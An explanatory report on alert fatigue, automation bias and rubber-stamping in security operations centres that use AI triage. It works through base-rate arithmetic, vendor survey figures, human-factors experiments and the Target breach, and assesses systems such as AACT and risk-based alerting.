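# Alert fatigue and reduced scrutiny in security operations centres that use AI triage

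## What a security operations centre does with alerts

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks, investigates alerts and starts the response. An alert is a notice from a detection tool that some activity may be an attack. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, and many centres receive more of them than their analysts can investigate. Vendors therefore sell AI triage, which uses machine learning or language-model agents to rank, explain, judge or close alerts. Researchers have repeatedly expressed concern that overloaded analysts may overlook a real attack among the harmless alerts, and that analysts who work with AI may approve its judgements without checking them.

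*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) puts the typical team at 2 to 10 people, although some centres employ hundreds. Most centres run day and night.

### One login, from log entry to response

According to Hubbard (2026) in *The Augmented Analyst*, every security operations centre collects data, detects threats in it, triages the alerts, investigates those that matter and responds to real attacks. A single suspicious login can go through all five steps.

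Suppose a clerk signs in to a company's email from Manchester at 9.02, and at 9.41 somebody signs in to the same account from Lisbon, about a thousand miles away. Each login leaves a log entry with the account, time, network address and device. The company's security information and event management (SIEM) platform collects these entries from across its systems, converts them to a common format and runs detection rules over them. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on language-model agents for triage, lists one such rule, triggered by two logins more than 500 miles apart in a time too short for the journey. The Lisbon login meets that condition, so the platform creates an alert and adds it to the queue.

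*State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports that alerts wait a median of 23 minutes and a mean of 55 before an analyst picks them up. The figures come from a survey of 250 security staff by Prophet Security, which sells AI triage and employs Kohgadai.

Triage is the first decision on an alert, whether to close it as harmless or pass it on for investigation. Junior staff usually make this decision. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes four tiers. Tier 1 analysts sort incoming alerts, and tier 2 analysts investigate the ones tier 1 escalates. Tier 3 analysts handle major incidents and hunt for attackers who have not yet triggered an alert. Tier 4 manages the centre.

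The tier 1 analyst works from a playbook, a written procedure for a given kind of alert. For a distant login, the analyst might check whether the address belongs to the company's virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user in Manchester appear to be in Lisbon. The analyst might also check whether the clerk has used the device before, and phone the clerk to ask about the login. The analyst closes the alert if the address is the VPN's and escalates it if the address belongs to a hosting provider that the company has no dealings with.

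At some companies, the person making this first decision works for an outside firm. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, lists round-the-clock monitoring among the functions centres most commonly outsource, often to cover nights or to provide a first line of triage that escalates to the client's own staff. An analyst at a managed provider sees the two logins but may not know that the clerk's department has an office in Lisbon. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners at seven centres, five of them managed providers, and found that missing context of this kind was one of the main shortcomings of security alerts.

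After escalation, a tier 2 analyst checks what the account did after 9.41, such as whether it opened payment files or began forwarding mail to an outside address. If so, the centre locks the account, ends its open sessions, resets the password and searches the logs for the same address elsewhere. Software for security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) can carry out some of these steps from a stored playbook. Staff then review the incident and update their procedures.

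### Error types and the base rate

A false positive is a harmless event judged malicious, and a false negative is an attack judged harmless. A true positive is an attack judged malicious. These terms apply both to the detection rule and to the person or system that later judges the alert. A thief's login can therefore be missed because no rule matches it or because somebody closes the alert. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) points out that the two errors have unequal consequences, since a false positive leads to an unnecessary investigation and a false negative may lead to a breach. A plain count of errors is therefore a poor measure of triage.

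Recall is the share of real attacks that a detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real attacks. The base rate is the share of all items that are real attacks. In security monitoring the base rate is tiny, which greatly lowers precision.

Take 1,000,000 events, of which 20 are attacks, a base rate of 0.002 per cent. A detector catches 90 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless events. It therefore raises 18 true alerts and, from the 999,980 harmless events, about 1,000 false ones:

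precision = 18 / (18 + 1,000) ≈ 1.8%

An analyst will find one attack in every 57 of these alerts. Better recall would hardly change this, since a detector that caught all 20 attacks would still have a precision just under 2 per cent. Reducing false alarms would help far more. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.01 per cent of harmless events, precision would rise to about 15 per cent. For half the alerts to be real, it could flag only about one harmless event in 56,000.

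Expecting a detector with 90 per cent recall to be right in 90 per cent of its alerts is an example of the base-rate fallacy. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) credits Axelsson with raising the problem for intrusion detection in 2000. It also cites work from 2000 and 2003 that put typical false alarm rates above 90 per cent, and in many cases as high as 99. Those percentages are shares of all alarms, whereas the 0.1 per cent in the example is a share of harmless events. Writers call both the "false alarm rate", so the same detector can have a rate of 0.1 per cent by one definition and 98 per cent by the other.

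### Benign triggers and the counting of false positives

If the clerk did use the VPN, the rule worked as its author intended, but there was no attack. The practitioners Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed called this a benign trigger, meaning an alert that correctly matches its rule but has a legitimate explanation. Another example is an alert about an outdated version of Java that the organisation knowingly keeps for its older systems. The practitioners used "false alarm" only for an alert with no real security event behind it, and they attributed most so-called false positives to benign triggers.

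The share of alerts counted as false positives can vary greatly with the definition used. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115.6 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the centre that protects a supercomputing facility in Illinois. Only 0.01 per cent of the alerts were connected with a successful attack. At least 27 per cent came from attacks that failed, and 49 per cent were benign triggers. The false-positive share is 99.99 per cent if everything short of a successful attack counts as a false positive, but at most 24 per cent if failed attacks and benign triggers count as correct alerts.

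The Illinois figures come from one centre with an unusually open network, and they leave out alerts from laptops and servers. They also show why alerts and attacks need to be counted separately. A single break-in through a misconfigured database in November 2021 set off 1,069 alerts of one type, and network alerts could not detect 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period.

Other studies use the term "false positive" differently. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), on the design of detection rules, includes alerts from harmless programs that happen to identify themselves to websites in the same way as a piece of malware. Moosmann and colleagues include alerts from a company's own scheduled vulnerability scan, although these closely fit the definition of a benign trigger. This loose usage may also explain an old disagreement between studies. Practitioners in an earlier interview study by Kokulu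 and colleagues did not regard false positives as a significant problem, yet 14 of the 20 people surveyed by Alahmadi and colleagues agreed that their tools produced them frequently.

A benign trigger takes an analyst time to close, as a false alarm does, and lowers precision just as much. The remedy for a false alarm is a better rule, but resolving a benign trigger requires knowledge of the organisation, such as a current list of VPN addresses. An AI system without that information will have as much trouble with the alert as a newly hired analyst would.

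### Four degrees of AI involvement

The lightest form of AI triage ranks the queue. The Lisbon alert moves up because the clerk can authorise payments, and an analyst still judges it from scratch. In the second form, the AI system recommends a verdict, its judgement that an alert is malicious or benign, which an analyst accepts or rejects. In the third, auto-closing, the system closes the alerts it judges benign and nobody looks at them. *CORTEX* describes one such system, AACT, which imitates analysts' actions to close benign alerts and escalate critical ones. In the fourth, the AI acts on other systems, for instance by locking the clerk's account.

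Automatic responses to alerts predate language models. Since 2020 the Illinois centre has used a router that blocks the addresses behind some alerts without human involvement. Many centres have avoided automatic responses. Before the 2013 theft of card data from the retailer Target, its security staff had switched off a function that would have deleted the malware automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues say this choice is common because frequent false positives make staff fear that an automated decision will disrupt the business.

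Figures for 2026 come mostly from vendors, and their questions do not exactly match these four degrees. The survey that Kohgadai describes comes closest. Of its 250 respondents, 40 per cent already used AI in their centres, so its findings about AI users rest on about 100 people. For queue ranking, the closest figure is an estimate by the research firm Gartner for AI assistants, which are features inside existing tools that point out important alerts and suggest next steps. Dropzone AI, which sells AI agents for triage, reports the estimate in *Our Take on the 2026 Gartner Hype Cycle for Security Operations* (2026).

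| Degree | Nearest figure for 2026 | Source and commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking the queue | AI assistants, with ranking among their functions: 20–50% of the market | Gartner, relayed by Dropzone AI, a vendor |
| Recommending a verdict | 57% of AI users have a person review every verdict before closure | Kohgadai, for Prophet Security, a vendor |
| Auto-closing | At most 43% of AI users, the remainder from the row above | Kohgadai, for Prophet Security |
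| Acting on systems | 43% of AI users: 30% for low-risk actions only, 13% for medium-risk actions too | Kohgadai, for Prophet Security |

The figure for auto-closing is an upper bound, because some centres that do not require review of every verdict may still have people look at most of them. No respondent granted the AI full autonomy without supervision. *Building a Trusted Autonomous SOC Beyond Human Scale*, from Splunk, which sells a SIEM and AI products to go with it, likewise classes 84 per cent of organisations as "AI-assisted or AI-augmented".

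Estimates of overall AI adoption vary with how the question is worded. In Crowley's vendor-sponsored survey of 444 practitioners for the SANS Institute, a security training company, 79 per cent used some AI or machine learning, but only 36 per cent had made it part of a defined workflow. The other 43 per cent used it informally, which could mean an analyst pasting a log entry into a chatbot. ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* reports a Dropzone AI survey in which 39 per cent had AI in full production and 39 per cent used it for autonomous investigations. An AI agent can investigate autonomously without being able to act on what it finds. A Dropzone AI executive says the company's own agents gather evidence with read-only access.

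By contrast, Gartner estimated that stand-alone AI agents for security operations had reached only 1 to 5 per cent of the market in June 2026. Part of the gap is probably a difference in definitions, since Gartner considers many products sold as agents to be assistants. Another part may be that people who answer a vendor's survey are more open to AI than most, as only 4 per cent of Prophet Security's respondents had ruled it out.

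The use of AI agents in security operations centres is growing, although the true level of use is uncertain. A vendor-contributed article in The Hacker News (2026) cites a survey of roughly 200 centres for the SOC-CMM maturity report, in which the use of AI agents grew by 118 per cent in a year. About 10 per cent of those centres said AI had delivered excellent value.

### Fatigue, bias, complacency and rubber-stamping

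Alert fatigue is the decline in attention that follows a long run of mostly harmless alerts. For example, an analyst who has closed forty alerts about logins from distant locations during a shift, all caused by VPN use, might close the forty-first after reading only its title. This can also happen in centres that don't use AI.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output over other available evidence. For example, the AI labels the Lisbon login benign and gives the company VPN as the reason. The log entry on the same screen shows an address outside the VPN's range, but the analyst reads both and accepts the AI's label.

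Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system too little because it is usually right. Nobody then sees the evidence that contradicts the system. For example, a shift leader who should reopen twenty auto-closed alerts a week finds no errors for three months and stops reopening them.

Rubber-stamping means approving a verdict without a check that could have revealed an error, as when an analyst selects thirty benign verdicts and approves them with one click. The term applies whatever the cause, which may be complacency, fatigue or a manager's targets, since some centres assess analysts by the number of tickets they close. Even if all thirty verdicts are correct, the analyst has rubber-stamped them, because a wrong one would also have been approved.

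An attack can get past a centre because analysts overlook the alert or because one of them approves a wrong verdict. An overlooked alert stays open in the queue and is counted in the backlog, and an investigator who later searches for the Lisbon address will find it unanswered. A wrongly approved verdict leaves a closed alert with an analyst's name on it. The next person to examine the clerk's account may read that closure as evidence that logins from Lisbon are normal, and a triage system that imitates analysts' past decisions could learn to treat them as normal too.

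The remedies can also conflict. More staff, fewer noisy rules or an AI system that reads the whole queue will all reduce the number of overlooked alerts, but the AI system also produces a verdict for every alert it reads, and analysts may approve those verdicts without checking them. A shrinking backlog is therefore weak evidence that a centre is missing fewer attacks. The number of incidents handled, the measure that centres most often report (70 per cent in Crowley's survey), is no better, because it does not show whether analysts were right to close alerts.

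## How too many alerts lead to missed attacks

An overloaded centre can miss an attack in three ways. The Lisbon alert may sit in the queue because no analyst has time to open it. Staff may have disabled the rule for distant logins after hundreds of harmless alerts, so the alert never appears. Or a tired analyst may open it, assume that the clerk used the VPN, and close it. If an attack never matched a rule, the centre missed it because of a gap in detection, not overload.

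### Unopened alerts

Respondents to Prophet Security's 2026 survey put the average investigation at about 75 minutes, according to IT-Online (2026), and 74 per cent of their organisations receive more than 50 alerts a day. Take a centre that receives exactly 50 and whose analysts each have six productive hours a day:

50 alerts × 75 minutes = 3,750 minutes = 62.5 analyst-hours

62.5 hours ÷ 6 hours per analyst ≈ 10.4 analysts

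That many analysts must be on duty each day, so if each works five days in seven, the centre needs to employ about 15, before allowing for holidays and sickness. A typical team has 2 to 10 members. With five analysts on duty, the centre has 30 hours of analyst time a day, enough for 24 alerts, and the other 26 join the backlog. More than a quarter of the organisations surveyed receive over 500 alerts a day, which at the same pace would require more than 100 analysts on duty.

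Hardly any centre has that many, yet the same respondents said they left only 28 per cent of alerts uninvestigated. Most alerts must therefore get far less than 75 minutes. Moosmann and colleagues gave analysts about five minutes per case when testing them on real cases from their own centre. At that pace, one analyst could get through 50 alerts in just over four hours. The same queue can need one analyst or ten, depending on how thoroughly they examine each alert.

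At large centres, analysts may have only seconds for each alert. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed some practitioners at large enterprises that received over 100,000 alerts a day and had fewer than 20 analysts. If 20 analysts split 100,000 alerts equally, each would get 5,000, which leaves about four seconds per alert in a six-hour day. Nobody reads alerts that fast, so software must group or discard most of them before an analyst sees any.

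### Surveys of uninvestigated alerts

Three vendors have published figures for the share of alerts that nobody investigates. Techzine reports the highest, from a survey by Vectra AI. Vectra AI sells threat detection and, in the same year, introduced an AI analyst to combat alert fatigue. All three vendors benefit if people believe that human teams cannot keep up.

| Survey | Share of alerts | Wording | Respondents |
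|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet Security, in IT-Online | 28% | Left uninvestigated for lack of time or resources | 250 |
| Dropzone AI, in ITPro | 55% | Never investigated or validated | Not stated |
| Vectra AI, in Techzine | 63% | Left unaddressed | 1,450 |

Part of the gap comes from the wording. Prophet's figure covers only alerts that teams lacked the time or resources to review. If a team deliberately ignores a category of low-risk alerts, those alerts could count as unaddressed in Vectra's figure but be left out of Prophet's. An alert that an analyst closed after reading only the title might count as handled in one survey and as never investigated in another.

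The respondents may also have counted different things. Alahmadi and colleagues found that some practitioners use "alert" only for the output of a single tool and call the SIEM's combined result an "alarm". A centre that counts the tools' output will report many more items, and a larger share unread, than a centre that counts what reaches its analysts. Vectra's respondents received an average of 2,992 alerts a day in 2025, down from 3,832 in 2024, while most of Prophet's respondents received no more than 500.

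The method of averaging can matter as much. Suppose one centre receives 100 alerts and investigates them all, while another receives 9,900 and leaves 70 per cent uninvestigated. The average of the two centres' percentages is 35 per cent, but 69 per cent of all the alerts went uninvestigated. A press release could report either figure as the share of alerts that teams don't investigate.

None of the three surveys measured how many of the neglected alerts were attacks. Nobody can calculate the number of missed attacks from the percentages, because one attack can set off many alerts. A team that ignored 63 per cent of the 1,069 alerts from the Illinois database break-in at random would still have opened almost 400. The surveys also count a wrongly dismissed alert as investigated and leave out alerts that a disabled rule would have raised. A centre could therefore improve its figure by reading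 faster or disabling rules, and miss more attacks as a result.

In Prophet's survey, 60 per cent of respondents said that an alert nobody had investigated later became a material security incident. This is the most direct evidence in the surveys that leaving alerts unopened causes harm, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because one incident in several years would be enough for a "yes". It also relies on people's memory of why an alert went unread.

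### Disabled rules

Forty per cent of Prophet's respondents said their organisations had disabled detection rules, or considered doing so, because they lacked the staff to investigate the resulting alerts. The question did not separate the two groups, so the share that actually disabled rules could be much lower.

Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023), in *Alert Alchemy*, interviewed 17 professionals at nine organisations who write or manage the rules for network intrusion detection. All 17 judged a rule partly by the number of alerts it set off, and 16 mentioned its false positives. Only three mentioned false negatives. The organisations had almost no feedback process for missed attacks, because a centre usually cannot tell that it has missed one.

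This process favours rules that raise few alerts. Developers at one security provider try out a new rule on customers' traffic and take a lack of alerts as a good sign, because real attacks are too rare to appear during the trial. A rule too narrow to catch anything would also pass. One interviewee said the aim was to make rules specific enough to avoid false positives without missing new variants of the same malware, and another described some rules that were too broad and others that were too narrow.

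Purchased rules are harder to adjust. Commercial sets often contain tens of thousands of rules, and the vendor's next update overwrites any change a customer makes. In practice, customers must either keep a noisy rule as it is or switch it off. Several organisations write all their own rules instead, and two of them write fewer than a hundred for each client.

Centres can have good reasons to silence a rule. Staff at one provider told Vermeer and colleagues about a new vendor rule that treated all traffic using SMB1, an outdated file-sharing protocol, as malicious. Attackers do exploit SMB1, but many companies still used it legitimately, and the flood of alerts broke the production system. Most interviewees considered such a flood the worst possible failure, because it can stop the centre from monitoring anything.

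Some rules set off many false alerts but are too important to turn off. A manager whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed had a customer that sold a "drop table", apparently a fold-down side table. Those words are also a database command that attackers insert into web forms, so every sale set off an alert for an attack on the database. The manager called the rule poor but said the centre could not turn it off. Doing so would have left the customer's database without that protection.

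A disabled rule, unlike an unopened alert, leaves nothing in the queue for an investigator to find later. Disabling a rule also raises the precision of the remaining alerts, even if the centre misses more attacks.

### Alerts that analysts open and dismiss

Analysts can misjudge an alert they have opened, even when they aren't tired. Moosmann and colleagues gave 12 full-time analysts six cases from their own centre, with their usual tools and 30 minutes in total. Two of the six cases were real threats. Three analysts judged traffic to an attacker's control server to be a false alarm, and one misjudged a malicious script the same way. Counting one blank answer, the analysts failed in 5 of 24 decisions about real threats.

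The analysts were right in 60 of the 72 decisions, but gave a correct explanation for only 22. Several said that information was missing, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the asset database. One analyst justified a decision by saying that everything was fine because the system had blocked the action. But a blocked connection to a control server still means that something on the network tried to connect. The sample is small and comes from one centre, but it gives a rough idea of how often analysts dismiss threats even without long shifts and rare attacks, which make mistakes more likely.

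People act less often on alarms that have usually been wrong. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* summarises laboratory studies in which researchers told operators that an alarm was correct 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. The operators acted on a similar share of the alarms. When they had too little information to check the alarms, they tended to obey all of them or ignore all of them.

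In the earlier example, 1.8 per cent of the detector's alerts were correct. An analyst who acted on alerts at that same rate would pick one in 57 and, without further evidence, would almost always pick the wrong one. Analysts often lack that evidence. An incident responder told Alahmadi and colleagues about having little respect for tools that raise an alert but don't show the reason.

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare, which is known as the **low-prevalence effect**. Wolfe and colleagues first tested this in visual search, where participants look for a target among other objects. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that misses rose from 7 to 30 per cent when they reduced the share of displays with a target from 50 to 1 per cent. Later studies found the effect in searches for letters, road hazards and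 signs of cancer. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, training does not remove the effect, since radiologists and American airport screeners are also susceptible.

One explanation concerns the criterion, the amount of evidence a person requires before reporting a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse the effect in these terms. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of decisions under uncertainty, gives the criterion for a searcher who wants as many correct answers as possible. Such a searcher should report a target only if the evidence is this many times likelier with a target present than without one:

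required ratio = (1 − p) / p, where p is the prevalence of targets

The ratio is 1 when prevalence is 50 per cent and 99 when it is 1 per cent, so at the lower prevalence the searcher will miss many faint targets and still be right nearly every time. For the detector with 1.8 per cent precision, the ratio is about 56.

A stricter criterion is therefore a sensible way to maximise correct answers, but a centre's goal is to limit the harm from errors. If a missed attack is 56 times as harmful as an unnecessary escalation, the required ratio for that detector falls back to 1. An analyst whose manager counts closed tickets has little reason to give missed attacks that much weight.

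Extra time may not solve the problem. Wolfe's group tried several changes to the task, including slower responses and two people searching together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only change that improved the detection of rare targets was the use of short bursts in which targets were common and participants received feedback, but this also produced more false alarms.

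The effect does not appear in every task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes an experiment in which participants, even novices, missed rare lesions no more often than common ones. The researchers suggest the task may have been too easy, because participants made few errors overall. If so, analysts are most likely to miss a rare attack when it closely resembles normal activity, as a login with a stolen password does.

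**Declining vigilance.** Psychologists have long studied how vigilance, or sustained attention to rare signals, declines during a watch. Their studies also suggest that people are more likely to miss items when they are rare. However, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments are brief, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the examiner moves on. An alert also stays on the screen, so an analyst will not miss it by looking away for a second, and the classic results may overstate how much vigilance declines during triage. Fatigue could still make the analyst stop checking sooner.

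**Tests with cyber tasks.** Triage also differs from visual search because the detection tool has already found the suspicious item and the analyst only has to judge it. Experiments with security tasks are therefore more relevant, but there are few. Sawyer and Hancock (2018) varied the share of malicious messages in a phishing task and found that detection worsened as those messages became rarer.

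*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* used alerts much like the Lisbon one. Fifty-two volunteers, recruited through computing mailing lists, security courses and the IT security office of an American university, acted as junior analysts. Each judged 50 simulated alerts about logins from two distant cities. They saw the number of failed logins, the type of internet provider and the likelihood of VPN use, and had a playbook with travel times. One group had 25 real alerts and 25 false ones, while the other had 7 real and 43 false, a false alarm rate of 86 per cent. The volunteers did not know the rate and received no feedback.

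| Result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts escalated, median | 83% | 86% |
| Real alerts escalated, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Precision of escalations, median | 80% | 33% |
| Mean time per alert | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |

The difference in real alerts escalated was not statistically significant, so the experiment gives no clear evidence that more false alarms lead to more missed attacks. It does not rule this out either, because the mean score fell by nine percentage points and the second group had only seven real alerts, so a single miss changed a participant's score by 14 points.

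The large drop in precision is mostly due to the higher share of false alerts in the second group. A participant who escalates 78 per cent of real alerts and 20 per cent of false ones, close to the averages in the first group, would have a precision of 80 per cent with 25 alerts of each kind. With 7 real alerts and 43 false ones, the same escalation rates give a precision of 39 per cent. The second group was slower, but it was not clearly worse at judging individual alerts.

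Neither group faced the conditions of a working centre. For the second group, one alert in seven was real, far more than most analysts see, and the session lasted less than an hour. Participants decided faster as they went along, perhaps because they had learned the task or because they were tiring. Sawyer and Hancock found their effect only when 99 per cent of the items were harmless, so 86 per cent may have been too low to produce it.

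Seeing few real attacks may also impair an analyst's later judgement. Dutt and colleagues (2012) trained one group on alerts of which 52 per cent were real threats and another on alerts of which 12 per cent were. Both groups then judged a set in which 32 per cent were real. The group that had seen more threats in training caught more threats in this test and raised fewer false alarms. Even a well-rested analyst may not have learned to recognise an attack if they have almost never seen one.

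### What analysts say about false positives

In interviews, analysts agree that the load is heavy but disagree about whether false positives are to blame. Of the 20 practitioners who answered the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 12 found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming and 4 did not. The 99 per cent in the study's title comes from one lead analyst, who said that 99 per cent of the centre's alarms were false positives "but we still have to look at them". In the survey, one respondent put real threats at 1 in 100 investigated alerts and another at 50 in 200. *CORTEX* cites the study as empirical evidence of false-positive rates near 99 per cent, which overstates the support for that figure.

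For *Security Operations Centers and the Battle between Mindfulness and Mindlessness*, Soliman, Mikkelesen and Seljåsen (2025) interviewed 12 analysts at five centres about how they cope. The analysts alternated between close attention and more automatic work, which the researchers call "mindful balancing". On this account, reduced attention is partly a tactic for getting through the shift. It is safe only if analysts can tell, before examining the alerts, which ones deserve attention, and a login with a stolen password may look routine. Interviews cannot show how often analysts choose wrongly, because analysts seldom find out when they do.

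The main contrary evidence comes from *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019). Of the 18 analysts and managers interviewed, 15 said that false positives were not a major issue. Only 12.5 per cent of the analysts and 20 per cent of the managers who discussed the subject named a high false-positive rate as a problem. Far more, 71 and 60 per cent respectively, complained that they could not see all the devices on their network.

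Besides the loose use of the term "false positive", who took part may explain some of the disagreement. Thirteen of the 18 participants worked for centres inside the organisation they protected, whereas most of the centres that Alahmadi and colleagues visited served outside clients. In-house staff can more easily ask a colleague whether a strange login is legitimate. Analysts at outside providers also have a motive to pass on doubtful alerts. One engineer said most analysts were afraid not to report an alert to the customer.

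All of Kokulu's participants also tuned their systems, correcting rules whenever they found a false positive. One manager reported being able to eliminate every false positive, but only by missing some true positives. Tuning can therefore make false positives a minor complaint while increasing the risk that disabled or narrowed rules miss attacks. The interviews show that many practitioners did not feel overwhelmed by false alarms, but not that they caught the attacks.

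### The Target breach of 2013

The theft of card data from Target is the usual example of an ignored alert. A few months before the theft, the retailer had installed a $1.6 million malware detection tool from FireEye. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, the tool detected the attackers' unsophisticated malware and raised an alarm. Target's centre in Bangalore noticed the alarm and escalated it to the main centre in Minneapolis, which took no action.

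The best explanation for the failure is that somebody dismissed the alert after it was escalated. The detection rule was active, and the first analysts opened the alert and judged it correctly. The tool still detected malware with automatic deletion switched off.

Whether fatigue caused the dismissal is less certain. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the security team may have been sceptical of the alarm, while Kokulu and colleagues call the reasons unknown. *CORTEX*, however, presents the breach as an example of the danger of "drowning in noise". None of the three papers says how many harmless escalations Minneapolis was receiving from Bangalore at the time, which one would need to know to support that reading.

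## How AI triage sorts alerts and where it makes mistakes

AI triage can process more alerts than any team of analysts could read, but it can also dismiss a real attack. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 87 studies of such systems and divides the work into four stages: filtering, prioritising, grouping related alerts, and assistance from language models. That assistance can include a written investigation. Few of the studies tested a system in a working centre.

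### From raw alerts to a written verdict

Filtering removes alerts that are almost certainly harmless before they reach the queue. *Carbon Filter* (2025) describes a filter for alerts from laptops and servers, where a single customer can face tens of millions of alerts a day. The filter reportedly removes more than 82 per cent of false alerts, and thousands of customers already use it. If a filter wrongly removes the Lisbon login alert, no analyst will see it and it will not appear in the backlog.

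Prioritising ranks the remaining alerts. It deletes nothing, but analysts will still miss an attack that ranks below the last alert they have time to open. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a transformer model for security work, shows how badly a ranking can fail. The researchers replayed 1.59 million alerts from test networks, combined them into 47,064 groups and used each method to select a quarter of the groups for review. The model's selection included only 6.0 per cent of the groups linked to attacks, while a simple ranking by number of alerts caught 42.4 per cent. A random quarter would have caught about 25 per cent, so the model was ranking attacks below harmless activity. It was given only rule names and rough counts.

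Grouping combines alerts that seem related so that an analyst can judge them together. DeepCase, a research system, groups similar sequences of alerts from the same machine. Analysts label each group after reading a few of its sequences, and the system can then close later sequences that resemble a group they labelled benign. An attack that begins with the same alerts as a routine software update could be placed in the update's group and closed with it.

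In a written investigation, a language-model agent searches logs and company records for information about an alert, then gives a verdict with reasons. It can miss an attack if it searches in the wrong place, misreads what it finds or follows a rule that closes alerts too easily.

Losses of attack alerts add up when a centre uses several triage stages, because each stage receives only what the previous one passed on. If four stages each keep 95 per cent of the attack alerts they receive, and their errors are independent, only 81 per cent of attack alerts get through all four.

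### AACT: a classifier trained on analysts' decisions

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system that predicts what an analyst would do with an alert from what analysts did with similar ones. The system was used at Sophos, a security company whose analysts monitor other organisations' systems. Two of the paper's three authors work there.

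For each new alert, the system looks up how analysts handled earlier alerts of the same category over the past 1, 7 and 30 days. It does this for the customer concerned and for all customers together. The most influential feature is a simple ratio:

investigation rate = alerts in the category that analysts investigated / alerts in the category that analysts resolved

Suppose the clerk's company had 60 alerts about distant logins last month and analysts investigated three. The 30-day rate is 5 per cent, which favours closing the Lisbon alert. The system calculates similar rates for the accounts and machines named in the alert, so the score would rise if analysts had found the clerk's account compromised the day before. It also uses the time since the category last appeared and a few fixed details, such as the number of accounts and machines involved. A model made of many small decision trees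 combines these inputs into a score from 0 to 1. The system closes alerts that score below a threshold set by the provider and ranks the rest for analysts.

During six months of live use, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61 per cent of them. Turcotte and colleagues estimated its false-negative rate at 1.36 per cent by sending analysts a sample of the alerts it would otherwise have closed. They estimated that it wrongly closed less than one alert per customer per week. In all but two cases, the events behind the missed alerts had also set off other alerts.

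Even a low false-negative rate can mean many wrongly closed alerts. In the six-month dataset used for offline tests, analysts had investigated about 13 per cent of alerts. If the same share of the 3.1 million alerts needed investigation, a rate of 1.36 per cent would mean about 5,700 wrongly closed alerts in six months, across all customers.

The researchers also tested AACT on synthetic data from the Austrian Institute of Technology (AIT), which recorded alerts on test networks with simulated staff and attacks. AACT removed 95 per cent of these alerts from the queue and missed 9.0 per cent of the malicious ones. A much simpler method, based only on how often each category of alert had proved malicious, missed 12.4 per cent for the same reduction in workload. Most of AACT's performance on this dataset could therefore be matched using only each category's past record.

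DeepCase missed 33 per cent in the same comparison if the malicious alerts it declined to score are counted as misses. Counting them this way is unfair because a centre could have passed them to a person. Without them, DeepCase missed about 7 per cent.

### Risk-based alerting

An attacker using a stolen password might set off three weak alerts in one day: a login from a distant location, a new mail-forwarding rule and a large download. An analyst might reasonably dismiss each one on its own. Risk-based alerting, a method popular among Splunk's users, adds up the alerts for each person or machine and notifies an analyst only when the total passes a threshold. Companies have reported large gains, including an 80 per cent cut in alerts, but these reports are anecdotal. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) reports what it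 describes as the first systematic test of the method.

They changed the method to score each alert instead of each person or machine, because an analyst who sees a high score for a laptop still has to examine the alerts that produced it. An alert's score rises with the severity of its rule, the number of other alerts on the same machine around the same time, and the number of different rules involved. It also rises if the alert is a rare type or comes at irregular times.

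The researchers measured the ranking by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true alert scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A random ranking has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking has 1. Across eight datasets, the combined score averaged 0.92, compared with 0.72 for ranking by severity alone. The best single factor was the number of different rules triggered within an hour, at 0.87. Rarity and irregular timing were not statistically significantly better than chance.

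When risk-based alerting ranks alerts, it has no single false-negative rate, because the number of missed attacks depends on how far down the list analysts read. In the two datasets with the smallest share of true alerts, the top tenth of the list contained 43 of 44 true alerts in one and 50 of 51 in the other. Analysts who read only that tenth would have cut their workload by 90 per cent and missed about 2 per cent of true alerts. If the list had been ranked by severity instead, they would have found about 29 true alerts in the first dataset and 8 in the second.

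These results may not carry over to a working centre. The attacks were simulated in all eight datasets, and only one dataset contained real background activity from a company. True alerts made up at least about 0.5 per cent of the alerts in each dataset, whereas at the Illinois centre only 0.01 per cent of alerts were connected with a successful attack. The best version of the score also uses alerts that arrive afterwards, which delays it by 30 minutes if the window is an hour long. When Uetz and colleagues restricted it to earlier alerts, the average AUROC fell to 0.75, barely better than severity.

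The method also ranks attacks higher when they set off many alerts. A thief who logs in once with the right password and reads the clerk's mail may set off only one alert, which would probably rank low. Uetz and colleagues add that attackers who know about the scoring could leave long gaps between their steps.

### Microsoft's incident ranking

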